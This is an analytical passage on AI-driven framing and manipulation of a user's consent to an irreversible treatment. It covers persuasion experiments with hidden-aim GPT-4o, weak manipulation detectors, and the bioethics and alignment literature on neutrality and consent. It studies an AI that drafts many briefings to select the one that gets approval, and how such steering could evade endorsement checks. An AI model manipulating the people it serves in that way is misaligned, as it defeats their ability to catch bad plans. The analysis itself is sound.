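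In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and sought GPT-4o's advice on it over 5 to 10 turns. The researchers gave GPT-4o a hidden harmful aim for some participants and a hidden aim meant to benefit the user for others, while a control group talked to it without any hidden aim. On the investing question, the harmful aim was to promote the belief that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants rated their agreement with the relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

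Ratings changed by an average of 15.8 points. This average can be large even if the AI has little influence, because it includes the control group and counts changes in both directions. Two people who move a slider ten points in opposite directions both add to it, even if the AI influenced neither of them. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief are a better measure of the hidden aim's influence, and they were about twice as high for people whose AI had a harmful aim. If 30% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise this to about 46%.

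Participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation, so the experiment can't tell us how long the change lasted.

### Whether the AI can foresee the verdict

To choose Mara's verdict, the AI must both move her opinion and predict which briefing will produce which answer. Shen and colleagues gave four models the transcript of each conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating.

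The correlation between the predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The predictions were poor in absolute terms. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have been wrong by about 15.8 points on average, compared with 14.3 for GPT-4o and 16.6 for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. Adding each person's demographic details and personality scores made little consistent difference.

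Weak predictions can still be useful to an AI that compares many briefings. Suppose the chance that Mara says yes varies between briefings on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the AI's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the true chances. The highest of 100 random values from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the AI writes 100 briefings and gives her the one with the best prediction, it raises her chance of saying yes by an average of

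0.4 × 2.5 × 10 = 10 percentage points.

With perfect predictions, the gain would be 25 points. The 10-point figure may be too high, because Shen and colleagues compared finished conversations from different people, and ranking alternative briefings for one person before she has said anything could be harder. But all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and better ones would probably predict more accurately.

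Judging by the same experiment, strong influence is hard to detect from a transcript. Shen and colleagues tried several existing automated methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion. Only one of the resulting scores correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and that correlation was 0.14. These methods may still be good at recognising manipulative language, which is what most of them were designed to do.

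### One irreversible decision

None of these experiments involved a decision like Mara's. The largest real stakes were an e-book and a £1 bonus, and Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided high-stakes subjects. Abeer Alessa, who led the study of review summaries, told UC San Diego that the impact "could be much more extreme" in a high-stakes setting. That is possible, but her experiment doesn't provide evidence for it. People might instead take more care over a treatment that could kill them, for instance by asking a doctor or waiting a week.

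Political opinions and medical decisions also differ in how much it matters that the influence fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In the experiments Vanguard describes, between a third and a half of the effect remained after one month.

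If Mara has the first injection the day after the briefing, she gains nothing from the AI's influence fading by the following summer. A waiting period could help, because on these figures about 85% of the effect would be gone if she had to say yes again after several months without another briefing. But the influence came largely from information, and she may have forgotten much of that too. Her second verdict would then be less influenced by the AI partly because it was less informed. Briefing her again would restore both the information and the influence.

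People also vary around these averages. As with framing, someone with a firm preference is less likely to change her verdict. Knowing more about the issue also offers some protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more. Mara has little of this protection, because she knows almost nothing about the treatment except what the AI tells her.

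The most important omission in these experiments is that the AI never explained a plan of its own. GPT-4o had nothing to gain from readers' opinions of a strike in 1919, so that experiment probably underestimates the influence of an explainer with a stake in the answer. The AI in Hackenburg's experiments had instructions to persuade people, which an honest explainer wouldn't have. Mara's AI has instructions to inform her, but it also proposed the treatment and needs her approval to go ahead. If its training rewarded it for getting plans approved, the persuasion experiments may be the better guide to its behaviour, despite its instructions.

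## Whether endorsement shaped by the explainer still counts

Mara's verdict still counts unless something more specific than the explainer's influence went wrong. Friends, doctors and advertisers influence most of the decisions people make, and few of those decisions are void. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether framing is enough to invalidate a patient's consent, because doctors have to word a prognosis somehow and need consent before treatment. Alignment researchers disagree about the broader question of whether anyone can separate manipulation from explanation.

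### A yes that could have been a no

In 2011 the philosopher Jason Hanna described a puzzle about rights. On a common view of consent, a patient has a right not to be operated on, which she waives by agreeing to surgery. Suppose she agrees after hearing that 90% of patients survive, but would have refused if she had heard that 10% die. Both descriptions are morally relevant. Her agreement suggests that she has waived her right, but the fact that she would have refused under the other description suggests that she still has it.

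Hanna rejects the view that only the patient's actual answer counts. In a passage that Samuel Director quotes in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Hanna argues that permission to operate can hardly depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked". Hanna concludes that the patient's consent is irrelevant to whether the doctors may proceed.

Hanna supports this by comparing framing to ignorance. If a patient agrees to an operation but would refuse after a fuller description, her consent is defective. Hanna sees no reason why such a hypothetical refusal should stop counting against her consent when the other description is just as informative as the first. Since framing is common and hard to avoid, he suspects that consent may not be able to waive rights in the way people usually assume.

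A hospital could then decide based on the patient's welfare. An informed-endorsement clause doesn't allow that, because it requires an endorsement. If Mara's yes doesn't count, the AI has to leave her as she is, and she loses nine healthy years because she is sensitive to wording.

Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, denies that a person's choice is invalid because she tends to choose differently when the same options are framed in an equivalent way. He distinguishes two ways a patient can be insufficiently informed. The doctor may describe the operation inadequately, or the patient may fail to understand what she needs to. The first can happen without the second, since a patient may already know what the doctor left out.

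That distinction suggests an answer to Hanna's comparison. A patient who would refuse after hearing more lacks something she needed to know, and her hypothetical refusal is evidence of that. But if she would refuse only after hearing the same facts in other words, she may not be missing any knowledge.

Sometimes there will be a misunderstanding, though, as with the readers who thought that 108 patients out of 100 had died. Gelinas raises the possibility that negative frames cause small failures of understanding. If they do, a doctor who knows this perhaps shouldn't rely on a negative frame alone. On this view, a reversal is a reason to check whether Mara has misunderstood something, and if she hasn't, her yes stands.

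This seems more plausible than Hanna's conclusion, at least for everyday choices. Director imagines a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad special because she would have ordered the steak special if he had mentioned that instead. Her order depends on something arbitrary, but she still made it, and he should bring the salad.

### Framing as a kind of ignorance

It is less clear that consenting to surgery is like choosing salad. Chwang points out that someone can validly consent to buy a bicycle without knowing how dangerous cycling is, even if the information would have put him off. Most bioethicists think consent to surgery is invalid when the patient is equally ignorant of the risks.

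Chwang tentatively gives two reasons for the difference. Medical decisions usually have higher stakes, which makes it more important that patients choose autonomously. Patients also can't be expected to find and evaluate medical evidence, while professionals can.

Chwang then argues that both reasons apply to framing. Inconsistent reasoning makes an autonomous choice less likely, just as missing facts do. Somebody on the medical team also ought to know about framing, even if few doctors do now. So he thinks framing invalidates consent wherever ignorance does.

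Chwang also uses the comparison with ignorance to answer Hanna. Patients are often ignorant, but nobody infers that their consent has no moral force. Doctors try to remove the ignorance, and Chwang wants them to remove framing effects in the same way. He requires that a patient actually consent, and that she would also have consented under the alternative frames. It isn't enough that she would have agreed if she had been immune to framing, because that is only a guess about a different version of her.

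Mara is about as clear a case as possible by Chwang's standards, because the treatment is irreversible and can kill her, and the AI knows vastly more about it than she does. He counts any difference in how the same information is expressed as a frame, so in principle her yes should hold across all 384 versions of a four-fact briefing. In practice, he asks doctors to address only the most important framing effects, just as they disclose only the most important facts.

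Two parts of this argument are open to dispute, the first being its assumption that responding to frames is irrational. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* denies that rationality generally requires people to make the same choice under equivalent descriptions, and Sher and McKenzie's account of information leakage lends some support to this view.

Director objects that high stakes and expert sellers are common outside medicine. People buy houses from realtors who frame loan rates, and the sales are valid. But a house buyer can compare lenders and hire a surveyor. If the AI is the only one that understands the treatment, Mara has no comparable way to check it.

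### Framing for the patient's own good

In *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013), Shlomo Cohen takes a more permissive view of steering. He concedes that a doctor who steers a patient may improperly exploit her cognitive weaknesses, but defends the practice in a wide range of other conditions. A doctor has to both benefit the patient and respect her choice. If the doctor believes that surgery is best for the patient and therefore tells her how many people survive it, the patient may get the better treatment without losing any options.

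Some of Cohen's examples are hard to object to, such as a deadline, which can make a patient think about a problem she has been putting off. He also argues, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, and that accurate statistics involve neither. The preference a patient ends up with is her actual one, while the preference she would have had after different wording is only hypothetical.

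In *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, Blumenthal-Barby (2013) replies that avoiding deception can't be enough. A doctor who offers a patient $100,000 to choose one treatment, or yells at her until she does, hasn't deceived her. Cohen could call these cases coercive, but Blumenthal-Barby thinks this wouldn't save his claim that steering can be acceptable even when it subverts autonomy. Chwang gives the example of someone who exploits a drunk person's agreeable mood to have sex with her. Her consent is plainly invalid, even though she was neither threatened nor lied to.

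Both critics also reject the appeal to actual preferences. Chwang thinks the argument would excuse keeping patients ignorant, since uninformed patients also actually say yes. Blumenthal-Barby compares a steered patient to someone whose neurosurgeon has implanted a preference. She notes that even philosophers who think such a person could act autonomously require the person to identify with the implanted preference.

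Comparing a doctor who mentions a survival rate to the neurosurgeon exaggerates the doctor's influence. Some people in the lung cancer experiment chose radiation even after reading the survival figures, and a real patient can also ask about deaths. But the comparison fits better as the explainer gets better at predicting people. An AI that drafts a hundred briefings for Mara and delivers the one most likely to get her to say yes has far more control over her preference than a doctor who tends to sound hopeful.

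### Influence nobody can avoid

Director has a more ambitious defence of framing. Suppose that framing is manipulation and that manipulation is always wrong to some degree. If a doctor has to use some frame, this wrong is present whichever one the doctor chooses. It therefore can't be a reason to prefer one frame to another, and the doctor should choose the frame that leads the patient towards what is good for her. The argument allows that an unavoidable influence can still be manipulative.

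An objection adapted from the philosopher Robert Noggle uses the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Jones was bound to bump into someone, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train.

Director replies that if Jones has to bump somebody, he should do it harmlessly or in a way that benefits the other person. In Director's view, the case shows only that people shouldn't steer others into harm.

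The reply depends on harm being the only thing wrong with what Jones did. Suppose Jones knows that his rival would hate the job, and pushes him out of the train for the rival's own good. The rival could still complain that the decision wasn't Jones's to make. Director could fairly answer that the subway case makes framing look worse than it is, because a push removes the rival's choice and a frame doesn't. The case still shows that people can choose whether to aim an unavoidable kind of influence at a particular person.

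Others also rely on the claim that influence is inevitable. Brooks (2013), in *Should we nudge informed consent?*, argues that people always choose within some context, so we should ask how best to nudge them, not whether to. Gelfand (2022), in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, argues that unavoidable nudging doesn't invalidate consent. He is surely right, because otherwise no patient could consent to anything.

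But this shows only that framing doesn't by itself void a verdict. A doctor who uses the hospital's standard wording influences patients, but didn't choose that wording because of what this patient would say after hearing it. Mara's AI could do the same. So the fact that framing is inevitable doesn't justify an AI searching for the wording that gets a yes, which the no-aim reading of the clause rules out.

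### How an accurate frame can mislead

In *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, Yeo disputes Director's claim that equivalent frames can't deceive anyone, citing experiments by the psychologist David Mandel. When a description gave only one side of an outcome, such as "400 die", 64% of participants said they had read the number as "at least 400" and 30% as "exactly 400". In another experiment, 67.7% of participants chose inconsistently across the frames when the numbers came with "at least", while 73.3% chose consistently when they came with "exactly".

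If Mara reads numbers in this way, she will take "98 in 100 survive" to mean that between 0 and 2 patients in a hundred die, and "2 in 100 die" to mean that between 2 and 100 do, although both wordings accurately describe the same death rate. If she treated every number in each range as equally likely, she would expect 1 death per hundred after the first wording and 51 after the second. Real readers presumably stay much closer to the stated figure, but they would still underestimate deaths after the first wording and overestimate them after the second.

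Yeo concludes that describing only one side of a treatment's outcome is presumptively wrong, because it breaches the doctor's duty to disclose the rates precisely. It can be permissible if it is reasonably effective, if it either prevents great harm or greatly enhances autonomy, and if no equally effective honest method is available.

The evidence that framing effects depend on the "at least" reading is mixed. Yeo acknowledges that other researchers failed to replicate the finding, and participants may have reported that reading to make their earlier choices look sensible. DeKay's experiment also found framing effects when people saw both sides of each outcome, so misreading can explain only part of framing effects.

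William Simkulet thinks the problem goes beyond misread numbers. According to Gelfand, he argues that nudging during informed consent is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitting. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, though all of it may be, and he misleads people about what he is up to. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who doesn't care about the history but praises the Founding Fathers so that the audience will think he is a patriot.

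Gelfand doubts that all nudging fits this description. It doesn't seem to fit a doctor who sincerely thinks the patient should know the survival rate. But an AI that chooses facts for their effect on Mara fits it fairly well. It would present itself as informing her while trying to get her agreement, and it would avoid false statements only because a rule forbids lying.

Gelfand also denies that a lie always invalidates consent. In one of his cases, a patient called James keeps joking while his doctor explains two treatments for a fatal cancer. To get his attention, she falsely says that her cousin died of the same disease within two months. James then listens, understands both options and chooses chemotherapy. Gelfand thinks James's consent is valid. The lie made James better able to decide without recommending either treatment, so the case does not support influence that favours a particular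 answer.

### Explaining and manipulating

The medical debate mostly assumes that people can recognise manipulation. Stuart Armstrong, who imagined the seven increasingly altruistic versions of himself, doubts that anyone can define it in a way useful for AI.

He begins with an AI that has the best intentions and something important to explain to a less intelligent person. It will simplify, leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, emphasise whatever helps the person understand, and play down whatever would confuse her. A skilful manipulator does all of these things too. A ban on falsehoods doesn't distinguish the AI from the manipulator, because a manipulator can tell the whole truth in a carefully chosen order.

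Armstrong thinks the only remaining difference may be whether the person ends up understanding the situation better. Better understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding the AI for it gives the AI a reason to aim for a particular state of mind, which is close to rewarding manipulation. This test also judges the AI by its results, although people usually think of manipulation as a matter of method.

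He doesn't conclude that the situation is hopeless. Extreme manipulation does differ from explanation, so developers can ban specific practices. An AI whose values are close to the person's will also have less need to manipulate her.

One commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that he had shown only that naive definitions fail, not that no definition exists. Another asked whether a teacher who wants her students to understand something is manipulating them, and pointed out that teachers measure understanding well. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He was claiming that people have to use some of their own values to distinguish teaching from manipulation, not that the distinction is impossible to draw.

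The objection about teachers is strongest in subjects where answers can be marked right or wrong. An examiner could test whether Mara knows the death rate and what "irreversible" means, but couldn't mark her answer on whether nine healthy years are worth a 2% risk of death to her. Even on the factual questions, a good score wouldn't rule out that the explainer had steered her, as with the readers of slanted histories.

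The same commenter suggested an AI that tells people whatever facts would be most valuable to them, given their current beliefs and preferences. This rule would let the AI choose facts without aiming for a particular state of mind. But it doesn't match what people mean by manipulation. A truth that can only make Mara sad has no value to her decision, yet telling her isn't obviously manipulative. Another problem is that true information can look worth having and still lead to a worse choice, as it did when Mara chose the worse lever in the slot machine example.

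Armstrong argues convincingly that omission and emphasis don't distinguish good briefings from bad ones, since both contain them. The argument that nothing else distinguishes them is less convincing. The explainer's reasons might distinguish them, and so might what the explainer would have done if the facts had been different. An AI that would have stressed the death rate if it were 20% is behaving differently from one that would have found another way to get Mara to say yes, even if both give her the same briefing today.

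### Manipulation and free will

Steven Byrnes thinks the concept itself is the problem. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that people ordinarily treat a person's will as an uncaused starting point. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action through Ahmed to Bob's will. If nobody interfered, they trace it only as far as Ahmed's will.

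On Byrnes's account, nothing in the world corresponds to that stopping point. Ahmed's deepest desires also have causes, including his biology and surroundings. The better an observer can predict him, the less sense it makes to say that some of his decisions start with him and others don't. Byrnes therefore expects a sufficiently capable AI to see human choices as one more system that responds predictably to interventions, so the idea of manipulation would have little effect on its planning.

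Byrnes adds that whether people call something "manipulation" depends partly on whether they approve of it. When they like how someone changed another person's mind, they call it counsel or inspiration. Advice on changing minds is therefore published under titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People* rather than as a guide to manipulation. He worries that an AI with its own goal, even one that sincerely wished not to manipulate anyone, could gradually shift people towards that goal while classifying everything it did as helpful counsel.

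He also reviews attempts at a more rigorous definition. One, by the alignment researcher Max Harms, compares what a person values with what she would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and penalises the AI for any difference. Harms offers it only as a stopgap, because it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Another approach counts something as an agent if observers can predict where it will end up more easily than how it will get there. But if an AI brainwashed someone into wanting paperclips, that person could still pursue them with surprising ingenuity and so count as an agent. Byrnes currently guesses that no definition useful for alignment exists.

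John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied with an argument that there must be one. He suggests that general intelligence works by breaking problems into subproblems and giving them to different parts of itself. A part could often achieve its own subgoal better by taking over another part, but a mind whose parts kept doing this couldn't solve complicated problems. So any strong general intelligence must have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at a similar way. He admits that he can't tell from this argument what that way is.

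Byrnes answered that the human mind isn't divided so neatly into separate agents. Someone who has ten minutes to dry a sweater before going out keeps the evening in mind while she thinks about the dryer, so she rejects a setting that would shrink the sweater. Wentworth replied that people do lose sight of the larger goal, and hardly ever keep it in mind as steadily as Byrnes described.

A commenter argued that Wentworth's point holds even for a mind that works on one problem at a time. A person who needs to buy food may set a reminder for her later self, but she doesn't consider making herself vomit so that she will be hungrier later and buy more. People seem to distinguish these ways of influencing themselves without any theory of free will.

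This is some reason to doubt that the concept is merely confused. A causal account can also distinguish a decision that would have changed if the treatment had been more dangerous from one that wouldn't have. Both decisions have causes, but the facts about the treatment made a difference only to the first.

However, Wentworth's argument supports the concept more than it helps with Mara's case. The parts of one mind have assigned subgoals, so each part has something definite that the others can avoid overwriting. Mara may have no settled view on whether to trade some old memories for better hearing. She is partly working out what she wants during the briefing, and a rule against overwriting her goals doesn't cover how an explainer should behave while she forms them.

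### Good intentions as a premise

Director's defence of framing explicitly assumes good faith, meaning that the doctor steers the patient towards the option that best achieves what she wants. Cohen's defence also concerns steering that benefits the patient. Debates within medicine aside, good faith is a reasonable assumption about most doctors, who can lose their licences and whose colleagues can give a second opinion.

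People add an informed-endorsement clause because they can't yet assume the same about an AI. Even an AI that means well may be wrong about what Mara wants, and she is supposed to be able to catch the mistake by refusing. If the AI frames the briefing to favour what it believes is good for her, the framing will reflect its mistakes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Mara refuses 10% of good plans and 60% of bad ones when the AI doesn't choose its wording to get a yes, and that she accepts every plan when it does. Suppose also that accepting a bad plan harms her as much as accepting a good one benefits her.

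| Of 1,000 plans | Good plans gained by framing | Bad plans let through by framing |
|---|---|---|
| 900 good, 100 bad | 90 | 60 |
| 500 good, 500 bad | 50 | 300 |

If *g* is the share of plans that are good, framing helps her only when 0.1*g* is greater than 0.6(1 − *g*), which requires more than six plans in seven to be good. A benevolent and competent AI might well meet that condition, and then Cohen's case for steering her would apply. But she can't tell from her own verdicts whether the AI meets it, because with framing she says yes to every plan. She needs other evidence, such as a long record of how earlier plans turned out.

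The interviews that Director cites on attitudes to nudging fit this pattern. The 21 participants generally approved of nudges towards healthy behaviour if they thought the intention was good. They also said that they wouldn't like to find out that somebody had led them to a decision without their awareness.

Another consequence of Director's position matters more for AI than for medicine. Director argues that framing is too weak an influence to undermine autonomy on accounts that look at how a person came to her decision. Even an evil doctor who frames a choice to steer a patient against her interests leaves that kind of autonomy intact. The doctor acts wrongly by failing in the duty to benefit her, but her consent is still valid.

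That may be the right account of consent. It lets adults make their own decisions even when somebody has influenced them badly, and a hospital has other rules for dealing with the evil doctor. But if Mara's clause requires only consent that is valid in this sense, a hostile AI could satisfy it with an accurate briefing framed to get a yes. The clause would then establish that she had made a decision, but it wouldn't give her the protection she added it for.

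## Requiring a neutral presentation

Mara could try to restore that protection by amending the clause so that her endorsement counts only if the AI's briefing presents the facts neutrally. Someone would then have to decide what "neutral" means, and some definitions rule out much more than others.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

A ban on evaluative words would be the easiest to enforce. The AI couldn't call the treatment a breakthrough, or write that "only" 2 patients in 100 die. The ban would help, but it would allow both "98 in 100 survive" and "2 in 100 die", along with nearly all of the 384 versions of a four-fact briefing. Some words are also hard to classify. A strict inspector might call the verbs loaded in a statement that the treatment "dulls" taste and "blurs" some memories. Scores from a taste test and a memory test would be more neutral, but Mara would probably find them harder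 to understand.

A second meaning of neutrality is equal space for benefits and drawbacks. If Mara hears four facts, she gets two of each, and 225 of the 495 possible selections qualify. One sets nine extra healthy years and half the risk of dementia against a monthly injection and duller taste. Another sets better sleep and free treatment against a 2% risk of death and irreversibility. Both are balanced, but few people would react to them the same way. If Mara sides with the majority of the facts she hears, the briefings the rule allows are exactly the ones that could go either way. Equal space is also misleading when the facts are lopsided. If a treatment had one benefit and eleven drawbacks, the AI would have to pad the benefits or cut drawbacks.

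The rule could instead require both frames, as in "98 in 100 survive and 2 in 100 die". That corrects anyone who would take "2 die" to mean "at least 2 die". But one of the two numbers has to come first. Counting the order of the four facts and the order of the numbers within each, the AI still has 384 versions to choose from.

Finally, "neutral" could mean a wording that every party accepts. Suppose the manufacturer, a patients' group and Mara's doctor all have to approve the text. They could object to any slant they noticed, but not to effects they didn't foresee. An AI that predicts readers better than they do could therefore submit only drafts that favour a yes in ways none of them would spot. Mara can't easily be one of the parties, because she would have to hear the facts to approve the wording.

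### A neutral frame, or all of them

The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp favour disclosing all the relevant frames. Chwang gives two reasons why this might not reveal what a patient really wants. The patient might be a pessimist who becomes too optimistic by her own standards when she hears the word "survival", wherever it comes in the sentence. Or she might fix on whichever figure she hears first, and so agree to a treatment described as "90% survival, 10% mortality" but refuse it when described as "10% mortality, 90% survival", in which case the doctor has only replaced two short frames with two longer ones.

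Director raises the same problem in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, and wonders whether also warning the patient about order effects would let a doctor solve it or would bring it back at another level. A coin toss could decide the order instead. Mara's verdict might then depend on the coin, and Chwang would still count that dependence as a framing effect, but her verdict wouldn't depend on the AI.

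Chwang also considers a frame that suggests neither gain nor loss, such as a pie chart with 90% of the circle coloured in for survivors. Some of what a patient needs to know may not fit in such a chart, and it is hard to imagine one for "nobody can reverse it". Even where a chart exists, somebody has to pick the colours, and a patient whose eye is drawn to red might agree when survival is red but refuse when mortality is.

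His more basic objection would apply even to a chart that everyone accepted as neutral. Two patients might both refuse an operation after hearing the mortality rate and agree to it after seeing the chart, even though only one of them really wants it. Some people identify with their caution and others with their hopes, so there is no special reason to think that a frame halfway between gain and loss reveals what either patient prefers.

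Chwang cites data suggesting that visual aids, particularly pie charts, can eliminate framing effects. If so, charts are useful because they stop people's choices from depending on the wording, whether or not the charts themselves are neutral.

### Trials that showed both figures

Patients who see both survival and mortality figures might still make choices that fall between those of patients who see only one. Several experiments have included a group shown both, mostly with imaginary illnesses.

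O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985), in *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, asked 208 visitors to an open house at a cancer institute and 216 nursing students about drug treatments. They described the outcomes as chances of surviving, chances of dying, or both. The answers depended most on whether the word "survive" appeared at all, as one would expect if many people resembled Chwang's pessimist.

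Four years later, in *Effects of framing and level of probability on patients' preferences*, O'Connor presented 154 cancer patients and 129 healthy volunteers with a choice between a toxic and a non-toxic treatment. Van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020) discuss the experiment in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review of 28 studies. They report that the toxic but more effective treatment appealed less to people who saw only the chance of dying than to people who saw the chance of surviving or both. The reviewers rate the experiment's quality as low.

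Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, showed survival curves, mortality curves or both to 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. People who saw only mortality curves understood what they were shown less well than the other two groups did. They were also less likely than either group to prefer preventive surgery, as Peng, He and colleagues (2013) report in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*.

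Peng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 420 first-year medical students in China, 404 of whom gave usable answers. Half of the patients in their scenario die during surgery, but 40 in 100 are alive after five years, compared with 20 in 100 after radiation. The students answered on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery), and these were the averages:

| | Survival figures | Both | Mortality figures |
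|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for themselves | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Students who saw both figures fall between the other two groups, about three quarters of the way towards the survival group, and their difference from the survival group wasn't statistically significant. When students chose for themselves, the frame had no significant effect, so the order of the averages in the first row may be due to chance. The version with both figures also had to put one of them first. It mentioned the survivors of the operation before the deaths, and then the deaths over five years before the people still alive.

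So far, people who see both figures seem to behave much like people who see survival figures alone, but *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians* (Mazur and Hickam, 1990) suggests that this depends on how many points in time the figures cover. Patients saw survival and mortality figures together for an unnamed serious illness. With figures for one month, one year and five years, they preferred the option one would expect after mortality figures alone. With figures for six points in time, both patients and physicians preferred the option people usually choose after survival figures. If that result is right, an AI that follows a both-frames rule to the letter can still influence the verdict by choosing how many points in time to include, though few people would call that framing.

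The Geneva survey of doctors and patients asked whether a new drug worked better than an old one, not which treatment people wanted. Here too, doctors who saw the combined figures answered more like those who saw mortality rates than those who saw survival rates. After reading survival rates, mortality rates and the relative reduction in deaths together, 70% of doctors said the new drug was better, compared with 68% after mortality rates alone and 52% after survival rates alone.

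The best result for showing people every format comes from an experiment on chemotherapy that van de Water and colleagues review. Participants first saw the benefit in one of four statistical formats, and those who saw a relative risk reduction were more likely to endorse the treatment. Once everyone had seen all four formats, the groups no longer differed significantly. But people reported more confusion with four formats than with one, and van de Water and colleagues rate this study's quality as low too.

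A both-frames rule therefore seems worth having for the sake of Mara's understanding. But it doesn't provide a reliable midpoint, or any reason to think that the resulting verdicts reflect what people really want.

### Teaching Mara to ignore the frame

Chwang would try to make patients insensitive to frames, which psychologists call debiasing, instead of looking for the right frame. He imagines a hat that makes its wearer recognise equivalent descriptions and respond to them consistently. No such hat exists, but doctors can give patients what he calls meta-information by explaining, at some length, that 90% survival and 10% mortality are the same thing and that people tend to react to them differently.

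Chwang cites some evidence that debiasing can work. In one study, a brief instruction to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects. In another, on medical decisions, the effects disappeared when people filled in a simple questionnaire that asked for the advantages and disadvantages of each option and the information that mattered most to them.

Director is extremely doubtful, and quotes Blumenthal-Barby's 2021 conclusion that there is little evidence that educating people about their biases removes those biases. She adds that so many small details trigger biases that nobody could avoid them all. Chwang himself accepts that people often keep other biases after learning about them. These doubts mainly concern *explaining* biases, though. The questionnaire gives people a task instead of an explanation, so they may well not apply to it. It still wouldn't help Mara with selection, because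 she can list only the advantages and disadvantages she has heard of.

Chwang also considers that different methods of debiasing might lead to different decisions. A patient asked to think like a scientist might agree under every frame, but refuse under every frame when asked to think like an insurance agent. He replies that there is no evidence of this yet, and that doctors could handle it in the same way, by telling patients that the methods have biases of their own. That is a reasonable answer for a hospital, but it is less reassuring for Mara, because her AI would probably do the debiasing as well as the briefing. It could try both instructions on its model of her and use whichever one makes her agree under every frame, so she would pass any test of consistency.

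If debiasing fails, Chwang thinks the consequences depend on the purpose of consent. If consent is meant to ensure fully rational decisions, a patient who can't be taught to overcome the framing effect is incompetent, and her consent is invalid. If it is meant to give her a reasonable chance to opt out, an honest attempt to explain the effect may be enough. Neither answer suits Mara very well. She added the clause to catch bad plans, which an honest but unsuccessful attempt wouldn't do, and she presumably doesn't want to lose her say because wording affects her as it does most people.

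### Verdicts that survive every frame

A stricter clause could adopt Chwang's test for consent and let the AI act only if Mara would agree under every frame. It would then not matter which frame was neutral.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel gave a general version of this idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Write C(*X*, *d*) for the options that a person would be willing to choose from a set *X* when the frame is *d*. Then option *x* beats option *y* if

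*y* ∉ C(*X*, *d*) for every set *X* that contains both options and every frame *d*.

In words, she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*, however anyone presents the choice. Suppose Mara considers three treatments, each against staying as she is, and would give these verdicts:

| Briefing | Milder treatment | Mara's treatment | Stronger treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, benefits first | yes | yes | no |
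| Survivors, drawbacks first | yes | yes | no |
| Deaths, benefits first | yes | yes | no |
| Deaths, drawbacks first | yes | no | no |

The milder treatment is better than staying as she is, and the stronger one is worse. The rule doesn't determine whether the middle treatment is better or worse than staying as she is. Three yeses out of four aren't enough to decide, because that proportion depends on which briefings somebody put in the table.

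The rule makes the choice between two readings precise but doesn't settle it, so a clause that uses the rule has to specify whether the AI may act when the rule gives no answer. On the some-briefing reading, the AI may act as long as refusing doesn't beat the plan. A single yes is then enough, because refusing can't beat a plan that she chooses over it in some frame. On the every-briefing reading, with "acceptable" limited to changes of frame, the AI may act only if the plan beats refusing, so she has to say yes in every frame.

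The condition could also very often give no answer. Suppose Mara has a 99% chance of saying yes to any given version of a four-fact briefing. If her verdicts were independent, her chance of saying yes to all 384 versions would be 0.99³⁸⁴, or about 2%. Real verdicts aren't independent, since someone with a firm preference will give the same verdict nearly every time. But the condition is very hard to meet for anyone who is close to undecided.

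Bernheim and Rangel suggest getting more answers by setting aside choices where there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Choices based on cumulative death tables would be good candidates, since many readers thought that 108 out of 100 patients had died. Setting aside frames can add rankings but never remove them. If someone dropped the last row of the table, Mara's treatment would beat staying as she is, so whoever decides which frames are confusing can decide the result, and that shouldn't be the AI.

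Nobody can observe all these verdicts in one person, but Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck, in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), show how much one can learn from groups who each see a single frame. They assume that frames don't change what people really prefer, that a given frame pushes choices in only one direction, and that people who would choose the same option in either frame really prefer it.

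In the lung cancer experiment, these assumptions imply that 56% of people would choose surgery in either frame and 18% would choose radiation. Among people whose choice doesn't vary, the share who prefer surgery is therefore

0.56 / (0.56 + 0.18) ≈ 76%.

The choices of the other 26% don't directly show which treatment they prefer. The share of the whole group that prefers surgery could be anywhere from 56%, if all of them prefer radiation, to 82%, if all of them prefer surgery. Getting a single figure requires an assumption about how the people who switch resemble the people who don't. Goldin and Reck suggest adjusting for observable characteristics, or looking at how the estimate changes in conditions that make more people choose consistently.

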